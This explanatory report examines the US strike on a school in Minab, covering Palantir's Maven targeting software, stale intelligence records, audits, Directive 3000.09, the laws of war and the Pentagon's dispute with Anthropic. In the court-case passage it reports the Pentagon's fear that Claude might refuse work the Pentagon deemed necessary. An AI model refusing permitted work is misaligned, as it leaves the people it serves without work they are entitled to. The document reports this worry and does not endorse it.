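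Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site (The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*). A missile site would explain why CENTCOM wanted to attack the base, but not why missiles hit a building that had been fenced off from it for about ten years, unless Cooper meant that the school itself contained weapons. The public accounts of the inquiry do not support that.

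### An inquiry that stays unpublished

The Pentagon normally assesses a strike in three stages. Cohen's sources said that within a week, the first two had indicated that American forces hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, though the sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike.

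A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed someone independent of CENTCOM and of any agency involved in the strike. This argument is reasonable, since DIA maintains the database that was wrong. But one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time. The source also thought that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and DIA's director later lost his job.

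Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the separate investigation in March. CENTCOM chose an Air Force general from outside the command, who submitted a report in April. The US official said CENTCOM then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers.

The delay has practical as well as political consequences. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information to avoid the same mistake.

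Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again in October. By then, according to The Straits Times, his advisers had told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Since the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, it could delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete. On 22 November, after the elections, the Russian regional news site 72news.ru reported that the causes of the strike had not been named.

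### What staff expected of Maven

According to Bloomberg's September report, some CENTCOM personnel expected MSS to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they probably took the lack of an alert to mean that the record was sound. The students in Skitka's study made the same kind of error when they missed events that their automated aid did not report.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Its claim about the data is hard to dispute, since the military wrote the entry for the school and its analysts failed to correct it. If nobody had asked Palantir for software that looks for outdated records, MSS did not malfunction by failing to find one.

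Software can mislead its users without malfunctioning. An officer who sees a symbol on a modern map, beside live drone video, may assume that the symbol has been checked. Whether the officer or Palantir is at fault for that assumption depends on what the officer was taught and what the screen showed, and neither is public.

The most useful missing fact is whether MSS displayed the warnings in MIDB and MARS. Aydogan describes the warnings as part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, which may or may not mean that they also appeared in MSS. If they did, MSS users had the information and Palantir's defence is strong. If the warnings disappeared when MSS turned the records into objects on its map, the software removed the one sign that the record was unreliable, even though it copied the rest correctly.

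The evidence does not support the claim that AI chose the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Cooper's statement that humans make the final decision on what to attack. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets, so the software may have changed the school's place on a target list. But the label marking the site as military was years older than the war, and staff working only on paper could have copied the same entry.

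### Which safeguard could have stopped the strike

If someone had copied the 2019 remark into MIDB and changed the site's classification, the building would almost certainly not have been on a target list. This was also the easiest remedy, since the analyst had already done the difficult part.

A fresh check just before the war would probably have worked too, since the Associated Press found that the school had features visible from the air that could have identified it as civilian (Ynet). This is uncertain because earlier reviewers had looked at the building several times since 2019 without changing the record. A reviewer may confirm in seconds that the building is still standing, but would have to look at the playground to tell what it is now used for.

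The commanders' decision to ignore the warnings is easier to understand if most records had one. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 targets had a warning about the age of their records, and that ten targets, all with warnings, had become civilian sites. (These numbers are hypothetical, though the total is similar to a reported figure.) A target with a warning would then have about a 1.4% chance of being a civilian site, compared with 1% for all targets, and the warnings wouldn't identify the ten. Even so, the commanders could have left the unverified fixed sites until later in the campaign, though they would have lost some surprise.

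The Pentagon left the entry uncorrected for the seven years between the analyst's note and the strike, though it was in no hurry for most of that time, so more time alone would not have saved the school. But haste gave commanders a reason to skip the new checks, which were the last chance to catch the mistake.

A full civilian-harm team might have caught the error, depending on how it divided its work. If each target took half an hour, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about 50 working hours each. One person would need 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks. Specialists who map schools and clinics would also have been looking for such sites. But they would have needed the target list early enough to check it, and commanders would have had to listen to them.

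That estimate covers only looking at existing images, which in Minab's case were already for sale. Replacing old intelligence takes much longer. When the United States began updating several thousand North Korean targets in 2017, it needed more than a year for the critical ones, even with satellites assigned to take new images.

Trusting MSS less would have helped only if staff had then done one of these checks themselves. The uncorrected record therefore looks like the main cause, and reliance on the software looks like a contributing one. This judgment could change if the inquiry finds that staff had planned a manual review and dropped it because they thought MSS had already done the checking.

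### The check that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir gave MSS a function that can "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Bloomberg attributed this description to a person familiar with the matter. In June, the Pentagon also introduced an effort to find such discrepancies with AI agents. Automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could, for example, flag a supposed barracks that the map shows as a school and send it to a person for review.

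A specific flag like this would be much more useful than a warning about age. If the function flagged 20 of the 1,000 invented targets and eight of them were civilian sites, a flagged target would have a 40% chance of being wrong, and one analyst could review all 20 in a day. The function would still miss the other two civilian sites, and staff who knew it existed would have more reason to assume that an unflagged target was safe to strike.

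The only publicly known result is that the function had identified "some anomalies" by September, according to the same anonymous person. Nobody has said how many there were, how many proved to be real errors, or whether anyone removed a target because of them. Palantir could run the function on the records as they stood on 27 February and publish whether it flags the school. That test would be easy because the developers know the function should flag the school, so the Pentagon would also need to try it on other outdated records that the developers had not seen.

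## What audits found and what the rules require

Government auditors have not published a test of whether the Maven Smart System (MSS) catches outdated records. Their public reports on the Pentagon's command software mostly cover money, schedules and security. MSS is not a weapon, and the rules on military AI were written mostly for weapons.

### No measure of progress for CJADC2

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, spent more than two years examining CJADC2, the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons. Its staff read classified plans and interviewed officials at all 11 combatant commands. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, published in April 2025, reported that the Pentagon had no framework for deciding which projects to fund and no way to track progress toward its goals. The Pentagon had asked for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 that year.

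Officials at several commands could not explain how their own projects contributed to CJADC2. In October 2024 the team in charge agreed on 12 functions that systems should perform, such as tracking targets and generating courses of action. None of the 12, as GAO summarises them, covers finding outdated records or checking a target before a strike. The Pentagon could therefore measure its progress on all 12 without learning how often its software is wrong.

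GAO also found that restrictive data rules were a major obstacle. A marking that bars foreigners from seeing a file can be hard to remove, even if someone applied it by mistake. One database with this marking is critical to the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The United States also can't put Australia and Japan on the same network if they have no data-sharing agreement with each other, even if both share data with the United States. Officials knew of nobody working on the classification problem, and CJADC2's leaders said fixing it was not their responsibility.

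Such barriers protect secret sources, but they can hide errors. The analyst's note about the school in Minab was in a tool with no link to the target database. GAO had warned in general terms about this kind of isolation ten months before the strike.

CENTCOM also told the GAO auditors that methods from one series of experiments had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. The 18th Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in a real operation and believed that AI could raise this to 5,000. GAO reported these figures without testing them. Manson later reported that MSS could process 5,000 targets a day with language models, so her figure may have started as a forecast.

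The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and part of the third, and said its existing process for managing groups of programmes would eventually provide the missing framework. The web page for GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) still listed all three as open in February 2026, meaning GAO had not confirmed any action on them. That month The Washington Times (2026) described another watchdog report, which found that the services were still investing separately, often without coordination, and that tracking the projects often depended on "who you know".

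### Security in the Army's new platform

The Army is building its own platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to connect soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. It is separate from MSS, although Palantir works on both. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) quotes his main complaint: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing".

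Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran applications from outside companies that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws awaiting assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could probably get into the system and stay there unnoticed.

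Without a log, the platform could not have shown investigators who had looked at what if it had led to a strike on the wrong building. An intruder who moved a symbol on the map might also have left no trace.

Anduril, which leads the prototype, replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which could be true even if the applications running alongside it had many. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing weaknesses, which is a fair defence because reviewers are supposed to find problems in a prototype. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Army leaders were saying that security had shaped the platform from the beginning and that they had excluded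 vendors who fell short. The claim about security from the beginning is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo. The Army may have excluded vendors after the memo, but no published security review shows whether that worked.

GAO's audit of NGC2, *Army Modernization* (2026), was published that same month and credits the Army with collecting soldiers' feedback and revising its requirements after tests. But the Army had no year-by-year list of units or estimate of the total cost for its plan to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. It had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 alone. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations and said it now had cost projections and a schedule to 2032, provided that the programme "remains fully resourced" (DefenseScoop).

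Army evaluators reported that an exercise in January and February 2026 had validated key capabilities of NGC2 but had not pushed its communications equipment to the limit. They left tests of jammed or broken connections, and a review of the system's vulnerabilities, to later events. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* reports that the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale in August, and in it one leader argues that moving too slowly is the bigger risk. The later tests may have gone well, but their results are not public.

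#### Cuts at the test office

Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether new equipment works in realistic conditions and to report to both lawmakers and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year.

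The services still run their own tests, and some of the office's work may well have duplicated theirs. But a service that has promised to field a system has a reason to judge it favorably, as does the company that built it. Public accounts of the cuts don't show whether the work that stopped included any checks on MSS.

### The dispute over Anthropic

A headquarters can lose even a well-tested system if the supplier and the government have a dispute. Anthropic's Claude ran inside MSS under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, dates the formal decision to call Anthropic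 a supply-chain risk to 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

By then the war with Iran had begun, and Claude was helping staff sort targets. Neither of Anthropic's two limits obviously ruled that out, because a person still approved each strike. In June, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. A company whose model runs on a secret network may have no way to check how people use it.

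#### The reasons on each side

The Justice Department mainly argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and could disable military systems during operations (Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026)). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

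Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to contest the label. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company argued in its latest filing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every contractor. The government said its decision was about a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

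Hegseth used two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the two laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk differ.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
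| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026, against the Pentagon | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Effect | The Pentagon may not use this label | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The same article quotes the California judge, Rita Lin, who found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

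The technical part of the Pentagon's worry is reasonable whatever the courts decide. A company's training affects what its model will refuse, and an officer may not find out that the model will refuse a request until he needs the answer. But the same worry applies to any model the Pentagon doesn't train itself, including the replacements.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

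#### How long the replacement took

In September the Pentagon was planning to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers.

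The Pentagon has confirmed that it stopped using Claude. Staff were still using it the week before that announcement, including for operations against Iran, according to people cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays BBC reporting. Lauren Kahn, the researcher behind the West Point study and a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard such tools are to remove once they are part of a larger system.

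Sankar's company sells the platform, so he has a reason to describe the change as painless. "No operational impact" could mean that the software kept running, which is much easier to see than whether the new models rank different targets highest. Staff could check by giving the old and new models the same hundred files and comparing the rankings, but nobody has published such a comparison.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI company and promised that this would never happen again (CSIS). Yet it still depends on one company, Palantir, for the platform itself. Before the dispute, officials told GAO they feared being locked into one contractor's AI software. MSS has since replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief (ExecutiveGov). If the Pentagon has shut those systems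 down, it has fewer to fall back on. Replacing the language model took about seven months with Palantir's help, and replacing Palantir would presumably take much longer because its ontology connects all the data.

### Ukraine's lost satellite images

Ukraine had even less control over its supply. It received many commercial satellite images from the company Maxar through an American government programme for partner countries. In early March 2025 the Trump administration paused military aid and intelligence sharing to press Ukraine towards peace talks. On 7 March Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian users' accounts. Access returned after American and Ukrainian officials met in Saudi Arabia on 11 March.

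During a gap of a few days in imagery, every symbol stays in place on the map while the evidence for it gets older. This does little harm for an airfield, but a four-day-old position is nearly useless for a Russian rocket launcher that moves every night, even though its symbol may look the same as before. Ukraine also had its own drones and could get images from European companies, and it is unclear how many targets it missed because of the suspension.

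The episode is a warning for countries that buy MSS. Poland's control over its own servers, keys and data should protect the records it already has, but it doesn't guarantee new American images or updates from Palantir.

### Directive 3000.09 and the line between software and weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" by a minimum review time or a list of checks. American officials have long argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

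Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, developers must test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and operators must be able to understand the controls. Most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are exempt from that review.

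Most decision-support software falls outside these requirements because it is not a weapon. Suppose a drone's own software mistakes a lorry for a launcher and attacks it. That drone would normally have needed two senior reviews. If MSS makes the same mistake, puts the lorry at the top of a list, recommends a missile and passes on an officer's approval, the directive requires no such review of MSS. The difference is that an officer approved the second attack, even if he spent only ten seconds on the decision.

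There are good reasons for the exemption. An officer can catch an error that a drone would act on at once, and military staffs use too much software for senior officials to review all of it. But the exemption depends on officers catching errors, and the directive does not require anyone to measure how well they do so. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, do cover software such as MSS, but they set no threshold that it must meet. One of them is that AI should be "traceable", so that staff understand how it works and can audit it.

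### What the laws of war ask of an attacker

The laws of war apply whether or not the software counts as a weapon. The most detailed rules are in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to:

- do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military
- choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians
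- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, commanders who doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the information available shows otherwise.

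These duties fall on people, so a commander can't meet them by pointing to a recommendation. But an honest mistake can be lawful, because lawyers judge his decision on the information reasonably available when he made it. Relying on software can also be lawful if he has good grounds to trust it for that task and has made the checks that time allows. If he knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong, he has reason to doubt each one.

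"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Staff may only have time for one look at live video if a launcher is about to drive away, but they can usually compare a recent image with the record if the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. Better software can also raise the standard. If MSS can search for conflicting records in seconds, a commander will find it harder to argue that the search was not feasible.

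*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, 2025) examines the use of decision-support software through the stages of planning an attack. Dorsey and Bo are concerned that speed and scale can weaken the human judgment that precautions depend on, well before anyone gives final approval. For example, an officer who receives a ranked list of 20 targets may never learn why the software included one target and left out another.

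The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and monitors respect for these laws, accepts that such systems can help by bringing together information about civilians that a staff would otherwise miss. It says the software should support human decisions without replacing them, and that users need enough time and understanding to question the output. For this reason, it has suggested slowing some decisions down. That conflicts with Hegseth's demand for monthly reports on cycle times, though a force could meet both by automating the search for targets and leaving the check to people.

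Lawyers also disagree about whether these systems need a legal review before purchase. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. This would not normally cover a database, but it might cover a system that recommends whom to attack, since such a system can change how a force fights.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

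Congress has mostly asked for information. Since the defence act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon has had to notify lawmakers when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the following year's act added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both requirements use the directive's definitions, so they reveal little about MSS. The act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to covering such systems by ordering the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models, including their performance and security. Even a good assessment of a model would not show how carefully officers check its output.

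Besides the House's plan to obtain the Minab report, a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents. Such a rule would be more useful if it covered wrong recommendations that staff caught in time, which accident inquiries usually miss, as well as hacking and system failures. A system can recommend bombing a school because of an old record without having been hacked or malfunctioned.

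### Whether an approval button shows control

The fullest public argument about human control took place on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't pass laws. Anna Mysyshyn's remark there about the approval button challenges the Pentagon and Palantir's position that people stay in control because they approve the targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that a faster kill chain makes it difficult to establish afterwards whether people exercised real judgment (Oliverio).

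Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate put too much weight on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its output later. He said that statistical software can give a very different answer after a small change in the input, and that it can be hard to reconstruct why. He also called for more AI training across the armed forces.

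His questions are more practical because investigators can answer them with evidence, but they are mainly about the software. An investigator could work out exactly why it labelled a lorry as a launcher and still not know whether the officer looked at the picture.

A few weeks later, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Clubic). That is about 14 seconds per strike. Planning may involve matching aircraft to targets that other people have already checked, so the figure doesn't establish that anyone approved a strike in 14 seconds. If those checks happened, there should be records of them.

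#### What the records would contain

A standard that an outsider could check would start with the time spent on each target, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose two officers each review 100 targets in 400 minutes, an average of four minutes per target. One spends four minutes on every target, while the other spends ten seconds on each of 90 targets and more than half an hour on each of the remaining ten. The second officer may have been careless or may have sensibly concentrated on the ten difficult cases, and an inspector could tell which only from a record for each target.

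The inspector would also need to know what evidence the officer saw. The software could save which images and reports were open, how old they were, and which warnings or confidence scores were on the screen. For Minab, such a record would show whether anyone had opened a picture of the playground and whether MSS had displayed the warning about the entry's age. It would be good evidence that nobody read a file that was never opened, though it could not prove that anyone read the files that were.

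The third thing to record is how many recommendations the staff refuse. Suppose an independent check of a random sample finds that 10% of a system's target recommendations are wrong, while the staff refuse 2%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, about 100 are wrong and 20 are refused. Even if every refusal was correct, the staff approved about 80 wrong recommendations. The refusal rate means little without the independent check, because a very accurate system should produce few refusals. A quota for refusals would make things worse, since officers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

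Officers might also leave files open to look thorough, or spend time protecting themselves instead of working on the next target. An enemy could learn from the records which kinds of decoy get through, so the records would have to stay secret and go to someone outside the command, such as the Pentagon's inspector general. The totals need not be as secret. Each month the Pentagon could give Congress the number of recommendations, the share that staff refused, the range of review times and the share of approved targets whose newest image was more than a year old, without identifying any target.
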